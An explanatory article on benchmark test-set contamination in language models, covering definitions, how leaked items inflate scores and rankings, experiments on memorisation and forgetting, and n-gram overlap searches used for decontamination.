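# Training on benchmark test sets: detection by statistical tests and insider reports

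## What a held-out test set is for, and what counts as contamination

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with reference answers that researchers use to score and compare models. MMLU, for example, has 14,042 multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, and MATH has a test set of 5,000 competition problems. Each question with its reference answer is a test item, and the usual score is the share of items a model gets right. That score measures ability only if the model did not learn the items beforehand. Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's questions, answers or close variants in a model's training data, whether by accident or on purpose. Test-set training is the practice of knowingly training a model on such material.

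The rule against training on test data is older than language models. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, in the essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, reduces benchmarking to splitting the data in two, letting model builders do whatever they like with the training part, and ranking their models on the other part. That other part is the held-out test set, or holdout. It is kept separate because a model can get every question in its training data right by storing the answers, which does not help it answer new questions.

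*Dataset splitting*, a page of University of Cambridge course notes, gives the example of a researcher who has 1,000 items, trains on 900 and tests on 100. An existing method gets 68% of the 100 right, and the researcher's own method gets 64%. Changing settings and retesting until the order reverses is tempting, but it favours settings that happen to suit those 100 items, so the notes advise using test data only once if possible. The four-point gap was also weak evidence, because with 100 items the standard error of each score (the typical error due to which items were drawn) is nearly five points.

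*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of items, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all potential items of a similar kind. Most readers of a score want to know generalized accuracy. The plain average is a fair estimate of it if the items are a random draw from all such items and the model has seen none of them. A contaminated score still measures benchmark accuracy, since the model did answer those items correctly, but it is no longer a fair estimate of generalized accuracy. NIST's *New Report*, which announced the work, gives the standard error as the standard deviation of the item results divided by √n, where n is the number of items. Adding more contaminated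 items therefore shrinks the standard error without correcting the estimate.

Inflation is the part of a score that would vanish if the model had never seen the test items. Suppose 200 of a benchmark's 1,000 items were in the training data (exposed) and 800 were not (clean). A model that solves 60% of the clean items and 90% of the exposed ones scores 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 90 = 66%, and six of those points are inflation. This arithmetic assumes that the two groups are equally hard and that studying the exposed items does not help with the clean ones. The second assumption can fail. When Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained models on copies of half the items in a benchmark, scores rose on the other half too (*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*).

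Researchers who assembled their own training sets could check what was in them. Language models learn from huge scrapes of the web, which also contains the benchmarks, and outsiders can seldom inspect those scrapes. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) opens with two students who both score 92% on the same exam, so the score alone cannot distinguish them. A model's score depends on at least five things: the system, the testing software, the effort testers put into drawing out its best performance, the population sampled, and contamination. Developers usually publish only the model and the score.

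### Training stages and statistical terms

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict general text, such as a scraped forum thread about algebra. Post-training covers the later stages, which shape how the model answers. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller chosen dataset, such as sample questions with good replies, and reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. The training cutoff is the date after which no text entered the training data, so a model with a June 2025 cutoff cannot have trained on an exam first published that September.

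Models read and write text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words; "benchmarks" might become "bench" and "marks". *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) counts about 1.4 million tokens in the whole MATH test set. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens that actually follow gives the probability of the text, and the logarithm of that product is the text's log-likelihood. Three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 have a joint probability of 0.01 and a log-likelihood of about −4.6. A model that had memorised the passage might give each token 0.9, for a log-likelihood of about −0.3. Membership inference means trying to tell from such behaviour whether a given text was in the training data. This is difficult because a model also gives a high probability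 to a trite sentence it never saw.

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the model is clean. Suppose a tester shows a model ten test items, each beside a reworded version, and a clean model would pick the original half the time. If the model picks nine originals, p ≈ 0.01, because a clean model would pick nine or more about once in a hundred tries. The false positive rate is how often a test flags a clean model. A tester who flags every p-value below 0.05 will wrongly flag about five clean models in a hundred. Power is how often the test flags a contaminated model, so a test that catches 60 of 100 contaminated models has 60% power.

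Someone who runs 20 independent tests on a clean model, each with a 0.05 threshold, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, recalls a cartoon about this problem, in which scientists test one colour of jelly bean after another for a link with acne until one passes the threshold. A p-value is also not the probability that the model is clean. If ten of 100 models are contaminated, a test with a 5% false positive rate and 60% power flags, on average, six of the ten and 4.5 of the other 90, so more than 40% of its flags are wrong.

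### Forms of contamination, from mild to severe

The mildest case is training on an item's source text alone. For example, a model may train on the news article used in a reading-comprehension item but not on the question. This is borderline because the passage is part of the item, but the model still has to work out the answer.

Definitions of contamination differ on whether test questions count without their answers. Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024), in *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, define contamination as any leak that gives a signal about the correct answer to at least one test item. They classify question-only leaks as transductive learning, in which a model studies the test inputs without their labels, because questions alone usually give no such signal. They grant that these leaks will probably still raise scores by making the model familiar with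 the material. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), which searched web-scale text for benchmark entries, counts question-only matches as a subtler form of contamination. The broader definition seems safer, because anyone who has the questions can have another model write the answers, and Palavalli and colleagues would call that contamination too. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) found that most contaminated multiple-choice items came with their answers, so the disagreement matters less than it might.

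Most people think of contamination as training on test questions together with their answers. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle benchmark, verbatim in reinforcement-learning data for Olmo 3, a model whose training data is public. The Olmo team has since corrected the error.

Rephrased copies of test items carry much the same information as the originals and are harder to remove. Decontamination means removing text that matches test items from the training data, and it usually relies on finding shared runs of words or characters. Some benchmark authors also add a canary string, a unique marker that lets developers filter out files containing it. Both methods can miss paraphrases, which lack the original wording and the marker. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) argues that paraphrases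 should count as contamination, and reports that models trained on reworded test items matched GPT-4, then a leading model, on three benchmarks. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) also counts translations as contamination.

There is less agreement on how broadly to define contamination. Spiesberger and colleagues use a functional criterion, under which a training item duplicates a test item if learning to solve the first is enough to solve the second. In one of their examples, the test item asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contains a differently written function that does the same thing. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) goes further and uses the term "domain-level contamination" for cases where training and test questions merely come from the same distribution, such as two random halves of one benchmark. Palavalli and colleagues,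 by contrast, regard training on a task's official training set as clearly legitimate. The functional criterion is a sensible place to draw the line, because without a limit any maths textbook would count as contaminating any maths benchmark.

The most severe form of contamination is deliberate repetition of test items in post-training. The dataset there is far smaller than in pretraining, so each item has more influence, and the developer can copy the test's question-and-answer format. Schaeffer and colleagues found in small models that further pretraining on fresh text dilutes the effect of test items, and items added near the end of training are diluted much less. When Palavalli and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early language model, directly on test items, it outperformed every version trained on the same items at an earlier stage. The allegation about Meta's Llama 4 models, which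 Meta denied, concerns this form of contamination.

### Practices that resemble contamination

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) separates "benchleaking", in which test items enter the training data, from "benchmaxxing", in which a developer optimises for a benchmark without seeing its test set. Several benchmaxxing practices distort scores but leave nothing in the training data for a contamination test to find.

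A developer can inflate a model's benchmark score by testing many variants and publishing only the best result. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote between anonymous answers from two models, and counted 27 private variants from Meta before the release of Llama 4. The researchers also submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Both scores had error margins of around 20 points, so the gap was noise, but a developer allowed to choose between them would have published the higher one. The bias grows with the number of variants tested. If 27 variants are equally good and the noise in their scores is normally distributed, the best score is on average about two standard deviations above the true value.

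Repeatedly tuning a model against the same holdout is closely related to contamination. *BAITBENCH* (2026) lists it among the ways test information can reach a model, in this case through the evaluator rather than the data. However, *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* found little evidence of substantial overfitting in more than a hundred Kaggle competitions. In each, entrants repeatedly checked their progress against one holdout, and a fresh test set decided the final ranking. Those entrants were working from scores, though, which reveal far less than the answers do.

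Training on questions that only resemble those in the test is harder to classify, and its effect can be large. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 56 base models (models before post-training). At equal pretraining compute, those trained after November 2023 beat older ones by about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, and both gaps shrank to about half a point.

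Leaked answers could in principle have produced the original gaps, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also tested models on two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag. Newer models had no significant advantage in the usual format, in which the model's answer is the completion to which it assigns the highest probability. An advantage appeared when the questions were rewritten as MMLU-style multiple choice. Practice with multiple-choice questions would explain this result better than memorised test items, which would not account for it. The researchers do not consider such practice malpractice, but it makes comparing two models unfair if only one has had it. *Best Practice* (2026), published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, warns evaluators about training on both a benchmark's contents and its formats.

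A model with internet access may also look up answers during the test. NIST distinguishes this from training contamination because it can happen even when the benchmark is newer than the model.

### Presence, effect and intent

We need separate evidence on whether test material was in a particular model's training data, whether it raised the model's score, and whether somebody put it there on purpose, because a yes to one of these questions does not settle the others.

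Some definitions do not clearly separate the first two. *FictionalQA* (2025) describes contamination as a leak of test information that inflates performance, so a model that saw the items and gained nothing would not count as contaminated. Such models may well exist. In the summarisation experiments of Palavalli and colleagues, including verbatim test items in continued pretraining mostly helped no more than including an equal amount of similar material outside the test set. Detecting exposure is therefore not enough to establish inflation, which requires a comparison with clean items or a clean model. In the Olmo case, the training data certainly contained the ZebraLogic puzzles, but measuring how much they added to the model's reported score would require training a second model without them.

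It is even harder to infer intent from a score. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists four routes into training data: scraped copies of benchmark files, blog posts and teaching materials that reproduce the problems, fine-tuning sets with benchmark-like questions, and deliberate inclusion to climb a leaderboard. *Infini-gram mini* adds other innocent routes, since some benchmarks took their questions from the web and papers print test items as examples. The same file can enter the data through a careless scrape or an engineer's decision, and the trained model may behave identically in both cases. Telling them apart requires records of how the developer assembled the data or an insider report, meaning a statement from someone who took part in the training or evaluation, or worked beside those who did.

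## How much test-set training raises a score

If a fraction r of a benchmark's items was in a model's training data, the model's score is a weighted average of its accuracy on two groups of items:

observed score = (1 − r) × accuracy on clean items + r × accuracy on exposed items

Suppose a model would get 60% of a 500-item benchmark right without exposure, but 150 of the items leaked (r = 0.3) and it now gets 90% of those right. Its score is 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 90 = 69%, an inflation of nine points. This equals r times the gain on the leaked items, 0.3 × 30.

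Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) use the same kind of mixture in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* to work out when an audit can detect contamination. They warn that score inflation is not the same as the fraction of test items exposed. If the model had retained less and got only 70% of the leaked items right, the same 30% exposure would have added three points.

Nine points is large compared with the standard error of such a score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error as √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of items answered correctly and n is the number of items. For 69% on 500 items, that is about 2.1 points. The 95% confidence interval, 1.96 standard errors either side, runs from about 65% to 73% and excludes the 60% that the model would have scored without the leak.

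### Effect on a ranking

Suppose five models would score 67%, 65%, 63%, 60% and 58% on the 500 items if none had trained on them, but the fourth model trained on the 150 leaked items. Its score rises from 60% to 69%, which moves it from fourth place to first.

The significance of such gaps depends on the standard error of the difference between two models' scores. If the models had answered separate sets of questions, it would be √(2.1² + 2.1²), or about three points. But they answered the same questions, and the same ones tend to be hard for different models, so some of the random error cancels. Miller's formula for this paired case subtracts a term for the correlation between the two models' results, and a correlation of 0.5 brings the standard error down to about 2.1. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and reached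 a similar rule of thumb, that on many benchmarks the standard error of a difference is about as large as that of a single score. On a 500-item benchmark such as SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, a gap of less than about four points could easily be luck.

By that standard, the contaminated model was significantly worse than the leader before contamination, trailing by seven points. It now leads by two points, which is not statistically significant, but a leaderboard sorted by score still ranks it first. Contamination also widened its lead over the fifth model from two points, which could have been luck, to eleven, which is statistically significant.

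Much smaller leaks can also change a ranking. If exposure raises accuracy on leaked items by 30 points, leaking 34 of a benchmark's 500 items raises the overall score by two points. A gain of that size matters more when models score close together, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, finds that the gap between the top models is shrinking.

Test-set training can distort a comparison between two models even when both trained on the same items. Suppose two models would score 60% and 80% on a 500-item benchmark without having seen any of it. If both train on the same 150 items and get 90% of those right, they score 69% and 83%. The order is still correct, but the gap shrinks from 20 points to 14 because the weaker model had more wrong answers to correct.

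### Why it matters which items leaked

For a single item, the gain is the probability of a correct answer with exposure minus the probability without it. An item adds nothing if the model would have answered it correctly anyway, and at most one correct answer, or 0.2 points on a 500-item benchmark, if the model would certainly have missed it. In the worked example, the model could already answer about 90 of the 150 leaked items, and the nine-point gain comes from 45 of the other 60.

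The same number of leaked items can therefore inflate a score by very different amounts. In each row below, 150 of 500 items leaked, and the model would have scored 60% overall without exposure to them.

| Leaked items | Accuracy on them without exposure | Accuracy on them with exposure | Observed score | True inflation | Inflation estimated from clean items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 60% | 90% | 69% | 9 points | 9 points |
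| Mostly hard | 20% | 90% | 81% | 21 points | 4 points |
| Mostly easy | 95% | 98% | 61% | 1 point | 16 points |

The last column shows an outsider's estimate of the effect of exposure. An outsider cannot see how the model would have done on the leaked items without exposure, so they use its accuracy on the clean items instead. This works only if the two groups are equally hard. The estimate is far too low when the leaked items are harder than the clean ones, and far too high when they are easier.

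Easy items may leak more often than hard ones. *Excess Separability* (2026) suggests that easy items are shorter, more formulaic and more likely to recur online. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) adds that hard items, which specialists write in controlled settings, circulate less. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice benchmarks, estimates each item's difficulty from which models get it right. The items it flags as contaminated tend to be easier and to separate strong models from weak ones less well, although on AQUA, one of the benchmarks, the flagged items were very slightly harder. The direction of cause is unclear, because an item that many models have memorised will look easy however hard it was originally.

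*Excess Separability* proposes a correction that avoids this circularity. It compares exposed and clean items of matching difficulty, measured as the share of reference models that answer an item correctly. The reference models must either predate the benchmark or have training data verified as clean.

Even with perfect matching, the estimate is too low if training on the leaked items also improves performance on the clean ones. Suppose this raises the first-row model's accuracy on the clean items from 60% to 65%. Its overall score rises to 72.5%, an inflation of 12.5 points, but comparing exposed items with clean ones gives an estimate of only 7.5 points. Shihab and colleagues explicitly assume in their model that no such spillover occurs. This assumption held in one large pretraining experiment described below, but not in the fine-tuning experiments of Spiesberger and colleagues.

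### Copies of MATH in the pretraining data

Most of the evidence on how much test-set training raises a score comes from small models that researchers trained to measure the effect. Commercial developers seldom train a second model without the test data for comparison. Researchers have released some matched pairs of clean and contaminated models, such as the Hubble models, which can also help in correcting scores.

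Schaeffer and colleagues trained models from scratch in five sizes, ranging from 34 million to 344 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The training data was educational web text mixed with zero to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, including the worked solutions. For each configuration, they kept total training tokens constant by removing web text to make room for the copies, so more contaminated models did not train for longer. Each copy is about 1.4 million tokens, so 3,162 copies come to about 4.4 billion tokens.

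Scores rose with the number of copies of the test set and with model size. The paper's conference listing, under its earlier title *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, attributes the improvement to superficial memorisation rather than a general gain in mathematical ability.

The researchers also compared contaminated models with a scaling law, which is a curve fitted to the results of models of different sizes. It describes how loss falls as developers spend more computing power on training. Loss is the average negative log-likelihood per token, so lower is better. A common form of the curve is

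loss = E + A / C^α

where C is the amount of computing power and E, A and α are fitted constants. As C grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the loss approaches E, the irreducible error. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted such a law to the uncontaminated models and found that a single copy of the test set was enough to bring a model's loss below E. On the fitted curve, no amount of additional computing power spent on the clean data would achieve that.

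This result concerns loss, not the number of problems solved. A model's loss on a solution can fall a great deal while the model remains unable to reproduce it. The value of E is also extrapolated from models of at most 344 million parameters. It applies to training on one mixture of general web text, and a clean model trained on other mathematics might well reach a loss below E.

### Long answers and random sampling

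A model that has memorised a multiple-choice test needs to reproduce only a letter or a short phrase for each question, but MATH requires a whole solution, and the model can make a mistake at any token. If it has a 99% chance of continuing a memorised solution correctly at each token, it will reproduce a one-token answer 99% of the time, a 100-token answer 37% of the time and a 500-token answer less than 1% of the time.

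In practice the chance of an error is not constant. A model that has already written part of a memorised solution has more to go on, so the later tokens become easier to predict. Schaeffer and colleagues found that in most of their models the loss at the t-th token of a solution follows approximately

loss at token t = E + A / t^α

with constants that depend on the model's size and the number of copies. (These are separate constants from those in the scaling law.) The probability of reproducing the whole solution depends on the sum of these losses. If E is above zero, every token adds at least that much, and the probability falls exponentially with length. If E is close to zero and α is at most 1, the sum still grows without limit, but more slowly. If E is close to zero and α is above 1, the sum approaches a finite value, so the model has a fair chance of reciting a solution of any length.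 Only heavily contaminated models reached this last state, which the researchers call deterministic lock-in.

In one exception to the fit, the largest model trained on the most copies had extremely low loss, but the loss rose again near the end of long solutions. This is probably because only 100 of the 5,000 solutions reach 800 tokens, and those were harder to memorise throughout.

The score also depends on sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At zero the model always takes the most probable token, and at higher values it takes less probable ones more often. Raising the temperature interrupts recitation, because a single less probable token can make the model depart from the memorised text. Across the models, a low loss on the test set went with a high score at low temperatures, but above a temperature of 1.0 the relationship almost disappeared.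 A drop in score at high temperature is not enough to show contamination without a comparison to a model that wasn't trained on the test set, because randomness also damages reasoning that doesn't rely on memorisation.

Fresh web text diluted the effect of the copies, but fine-tuning on MATH's official training problems, which are separate from the test problems, raised the test scores of lightly contaminated models and lowered those of heavily contaminated ones. The researchers attribute the drop to the new problems overwriting memorised solutions. A developer could mistake this loss of memorised answers for a sign that the fine-tuning went badly.

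The project also found a large measurement error unrelated to contamination. A scoring function in the LM Evaluation Harness, a widely used testing program, removed the marker around a final answer before trying to read the answer, so it marked many correct answers wrong. MATH's own reference solutions scored only about 70% when the researchers submitted them. The correction was released in August 2025. Anyone comparing MATH scores from before and after it could mistake the change in scores for inflation.

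### Forgetting during pretraining

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, ran a similar experiment with multiple-choice questions and larger models. They pooled seven benchmarks, including MMLU and HellaSwag, and kept 10,000 questions out of training. They inserted other questions, with the correct answers, at random positions in web text, between four and 144 times each. The table gives the accuracy of models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, the best balance between model size and training data as estimated by the 2022 Chinchilla scaling law.

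| Parameters | Questions never seen | Seen 4 times | Seen 12 times | Seen 144 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

Four copies of the test questions in the training data raised the smallest model's score on those questions by about six points and the two largest models' scores by more than 15. From the result for the 774-million-parameter model, Bordt and colleagues estimate that a single copy could add as much as three points. One copy of 10,000 questions would make up about 0.003% of that model's training data. These gains apply only to leaked questions, so the overall gain equals the gain on those questions times the share of the benchmark that leaked. If 30% of a benchmark appeared four times in the 1.6-billion-parameter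 model's training data, the model's overall score would rise by just under five points.

The comparison is more reliable than most because the researchers chose at random which questions to leak, so easy questions were no more likely to leak than hard ones. They also removed near-duplicates, which were common in all the benchmarks, and checked whether training on the leaked questions raised scores on the others. A model that had memorised its leaked questions well enough to get over 97% right scored 42.2% on the 10,000 unseen questions, against 41.9% for a model with no contamination.

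The gain shrinks as the model trains on more data. For the 124-million-parameter model, the Chinchilla amount of data is 2.5 billion tokens. When the model trained on twice that amount, with 12 copies of each question, it gained 18 points. At 15 times the Chinchilla amount, the gain was too small to distinguish from zero. To find out why, the researchers inserted the questions only during a short period early in training and then continued with fresh text. The advantage was still visible after one Chinchilla amount of fresh text but had disappeared after five, even for questions the model had seen 144 times.

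The fresh text mattered, because some of the model's advantage on the exposed questions remained when the researchers instead trained it repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens. Questions spread evenly across the whole training run had a stronger effect than questions concentrated near the end, and questions seen early had the weakest. Web copies of a popular benchmark would probably be spread throughout training in this way.

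Bordt and colleagues then tried the experiment on a partly trained version of OLMo-7B, a much larger open model with about seven billion parameters. They inserted four copies of four benchmarks into its training data, and accuracy rose by 17 points on average. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that increase was gone. Two of the benchmarks no longer showed significant inflation, and on the other two, HellaSwag and PIQA, about two points of inflation remained.

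Models forget earlier training data partly because of weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step. For example, with a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, each step multiplies the parameters by 0.99997, so after 100,000 steps only about 5% of an earlier update's direct contribution remains. In the 124-million-parameter model, measured forgetting was always faster than this calculation predicts, so the researchers use the calculation as a rough lower limit on forgetting in models too expensive to experiment on. It suggests that by the end of training, OLMo-7B had forgotten the first 40% of its training data and Meta's Llama 3 405B had forgotten the first 10%.

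That leaves 90% of Llama 3's training data in which leaked items might still affect scores. Meta estimated in its own report that contamination could have added up to eight points on PIQA and 14 on HellaSwag. Those estimates compare questions that overlap with the training data to questions that do not, so a difference in difficulty could account for part of the estimated gains. Still, they are a reason not to assume that a long training run alone removes inflation. The forgetting experiments also covered only pretraining and exact copies, but reworded copies can raise scores too.

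One copy of a test set can beat the limit of a scaling law, yet 144 copies can have no effect. *The Contamination Paradox* attributes the difference to dose, the share of the pretraining data that consists of benchmark tokens. A model memorises a test set if it has enough capacity and if doing so noticeably reduces its training loss. One copy of the MATH test set is one token in 5,000 in a training run of seven billion tokens, the size Bordt and colleagues used for some of their models. In a run of 15 trillion tokens, the reported figure for Llama 3 70B, it is about one token in 11 million. Dose is probably the main reason the small-model results look so alarming, though the experiments with fresh text show that the timing of the exposure also matters.

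### How post-training can bring the gain back

A model that no longer scores higher on leaked items may still have retained something from them. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, tested this with Qwen2.5 (0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters) and Gemma 3 (one and four billion). They pretrained each model on another 25 billion tokens, once without the test items from GSM8K and MBPP, a set of basic Python programming problems, and once with five copies of those items in the first two billion tokens.

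The contaminated models' scores jumped when the test items appeared in the training data, then fell back. By the end of pretraining there was no consistent difference between the contaminated and uncontaminated versions, which agrees with what Bordt and colleagues found. The researchers then post-trained both versions on each benchmark's official training problems, which contained no test items. They used either supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions, or GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. In GRPO the model writes a group of answers to each question, in this case 16, and training reinforces those that earn a higher reward than the rest.

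A check for inflation at the end of pretraining would have found almost none, but the gap returned after post-training. The contaminated version then led by more than two points in every reported comparison but one, and by as much as four points for the smallest model. Supervised fine-tuning restored more of the advantage than GRPO in every model except the smallest.

The individual gaps are fairly uncertain. Kocyigit and Yildirim give 95% confidence intervals calculated from the number of test items. At 50% accuracy, their formula gives a margin of nearly four points either way on GSM8K's 1,319 test questions and about six on MBPP's 500. Many of the gaps are smaller than that. The formula makes the margins somewhat too wide by treating the two versions as if they had answered different questions, but it also leaves out the variation between training runs. The best evidence for the effect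 is that almost all the gaps are in the same direction.

The test items may also have made the models better at mathematics and programming. To check, the researchers tested both versions on two related benchmarks: GSM-Plus, a set of altered GSM8K questions, and HumanEval, another set of Python problems. After supervised fine-tuning, the contaminated models' advantage had grown on the leaked benchmarks but hardly at all on the related ones, which is what memorisation would produce. After GRPO they had an advantage on both, though a smaller one on the related benchmarks. Kocyigit and Yildirim take this as a sign that reinforcement learning turned some of the leaked material into more general skill. HumanEval is better evidence for this than GSM-Plus, because a model could gain on altered GSM8K questions by partly recalling the originals.

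With supervised fine-tuning, larger models gained more on GSM8K relative to GSM-Plus, so a larger share of their gain was specific to the leaked questions. With GRPO, the difference between the two gains shrank as model size increased and eventually became negative. This is weak evidence of a trend because it comes from only four models in two families, the largest with four billion parameters.

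## Searching the training data for test questions

A developer that has kept its training data can search it for test items instead of inferring their presence from the model's answers. The usual method is an overlap search, which finds runs of words that a test item and a training document share. A match is evidence only that the training data contained test material.

### How an overlap search works

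The first step, normalisation, removes differences that do not matter. *MixtureVitae* (2025), which presents an open pretraining dataset, gives a typical sequence: convert different encodings of the same character to one form, lowercase everything, split the text into words, and drop common words such as "the" and "of". The program then cuts the text into n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. A text of L words contains L − n + 1 n-grams, so a 17-word question has ten 8-grams.

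Benchmarks are much smaller than training data, so developers usually build an index from the benchmarks and check each training document against it. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes an index of hashed 8-grams. A hash is a short number computed from a text, and a program can compare hashes faster than texts. An outsider who wants to check many benchmarks against one corpus does better to index the corpus, as *Infini-gram mini* did.

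The program then applies a threshold. Some tools flag a text for a single matching n-gram, while others require the matches to cover a minimum fraction of the text.

A developer who finds a match can delete the training text, but this only helps before training. After training, the developer can still flag the test item and report a score without the flagged items, though this leaves the contamination in the model. According to *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025), the developers of GPT-3 (2020) and Llama 3 (2024) used n-gram matches to remove suspect items from benchmarks, while Microsoft's Phi-4 team (2024) used them to remove text from the training data.

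Suppose the test item is "A baker sells 12 loaves an hour. How many loaves does the baker sell in 5 hours?" It has 17 words, and for simplicity the search keeps common words such as "the". The table shows how many of the item's n-grams appear in each of four possible training texts.

| Training text | Longest shared run | 4-grams found (of 14) | 8-grams found (of 10) | 13-grams found (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
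| An exact copy | 17 words | 14 | 10 | 5 |
| The same, but with "does she sell" for "does the baker sell" | 11 words | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| "A factory makes 40 toys an hour. How many toys does the factory make in 5 hours?" | 4 words | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "Every hour a bakery sells a dozen loaves. What are its sales after five hours?" | 1 word | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If one shared n-gram is enough for a match, a search with n = 4 wrongly flags the toy factory text, which shares only "an hour how many" with the test item. A search with n = 13 misses a copy that differs by one pronoun. Of the three values here, n = 8 works best, but a search with any n that finds the bakery question also flags a great deal of unrelated text.

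Searching for long n-grams also fails on short items. The baker question has only about 11 words once its common words are removed, so it contains no 13-gram, and a tool that looks only for 13-grams could not find even an exact copy.

### Boilerplate and thresholds

Even a long match can be a false positive. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) gives examples of 13-grams that are common in exams of every kind, such as "a i only b ii only c iii only d ii and iii". The Phi-4 developers therefore keep a list of common 13-grams and try not to remove text because of them. They treat any other 13-gram match as contamination. They also count 7-gram matches, with one threshold for contamination and another for partial contamination, which helps detect slightly edited copies.

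*MixtureVitae* filters out exam instructions and similar boilerplate before building the index. It also removes every 13-gram that occurs in both a benchmark's official training questions and its test questions. This removes shared templates, but if a test item nearly duplicates a training question, the search ignores most of that item.

Thresholds based on a share of the text depend on which text the developer measures. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025), on a cybersecurity model, sets the threshold at half of a sample's tokens, using 8-grams. In the baker example, 8-grams shared with the pronoun copy cover 11 of the test item's 17 words (65%), so a rule of this kind would flag it.

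Measuring overlap as a share of the training document gives very different results. For *Infini-gram* (2024), a language model built from n-gram counts, the developers discarded a document if at least 80% of its 13-grams occurred in the evaluation data. They removed 730,437 of the 931 million documents in one corpus, or 0.08%, and 84% of the removed documents came from the code-hosting site GitHub. The rule suited their purpose because they were testing on whole documents and wanted to remove copies. But it would miss test questions quoted in much longer web pages. A 1,000-word page that quotes a 60-word question in full shares only 48 of its 988 13-grams with the benchmark, about 5%, so it would stay in the training data.

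*A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* says that excessive filtering removes useful text and can make the model worse, while missed matches inflate its scores. The survey adds that n-gram matching relies heavily on trial-and-error tuning.

A developer can choose the threshold for flagging items by its effect on scores. Suppose 100 of 500 items were exposed, and the model gets 90% of those right but only 60% of the clean ones. A perfect search would show a gap of 30 points between flagged and unflagged items. A very strict threshold might flag only 50 of the exposed items. The other 50 would raise the unflagged score to 63% and narrow the gap to 27 points. A very loose threshold might flag all 100 exposed items along with 200 clean ones, which would lower the flagged score to 70% and narrow the gap to 10 points.

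Both kinds of error shrink the gap, so the threshold with the widest gap is probably close to the most accurate one. But the widest of many gaps is partly due to chance, so it is safer to choose the threshold using one set of models and estimate inflation using another. The method also assumes that flagged and unflagged items are equally hard.

### What open-data developers do

The Allen Institute for AI wrote a search tool called decon for its Olmo 3 models. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers focused decontamination on midtraining (a shorter stage on selected data between general pretraining and post-training) and on the stage that trains the model to handle long documents. They removed training data that matched any part of any benchmark in their test suite. This included matches with the benchmarks' official training questions, because the developers score some benchmarks on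 those questions to get a larger sample.

They focused on the later stages because earlier studies, including the one by Bordt and colleagues, suggested that models memorise most strongly near the end of training. The evidence only partly supports that decision. Bordt and colleagues found a stronger effect from copies spread throughout training than from copies near the end, and post-training can restore an advantage that seemed to have disappeared. Even if the midtraining data is clean, test questions can enter at later stages. Spiesberger and colleagues found the ZebraLogic puzzles in Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data.

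The decon tool saves time by checking n-grams at regular intervals instead of checking them all, which makes short matches easier to miss. A tool that checks every s-th n-gram is certain to find a shared run of words only if the run is at least n + s − 1 words long. With 8-grams and an interval of ten, that would be 17 words, the length of the whole baker question.

Other developers have since adopted the tool. *FLUX* (2026), a project on preparing pretraining data, ran it on about 62 million documents and nine benchmarks and found overlaps in 243 documents, or about four in a million. The share of documents is a poor measure of how much of a benchmark leaked, because one document can contain many questions. The 117 documents that matched MMLU accounted for 322 matches with its test items. If those were all different items, the documents contained 2.3% of the MMLU test set. If the leak raised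 accuracy on those items by 30 points, it could have added 0.7 points to the overall MMLU score.

The *FLUX* developers removed all 243 documents and describe the result as "contamination-free". That description is too strong, because the tool searches only for exact and near-exact matches.

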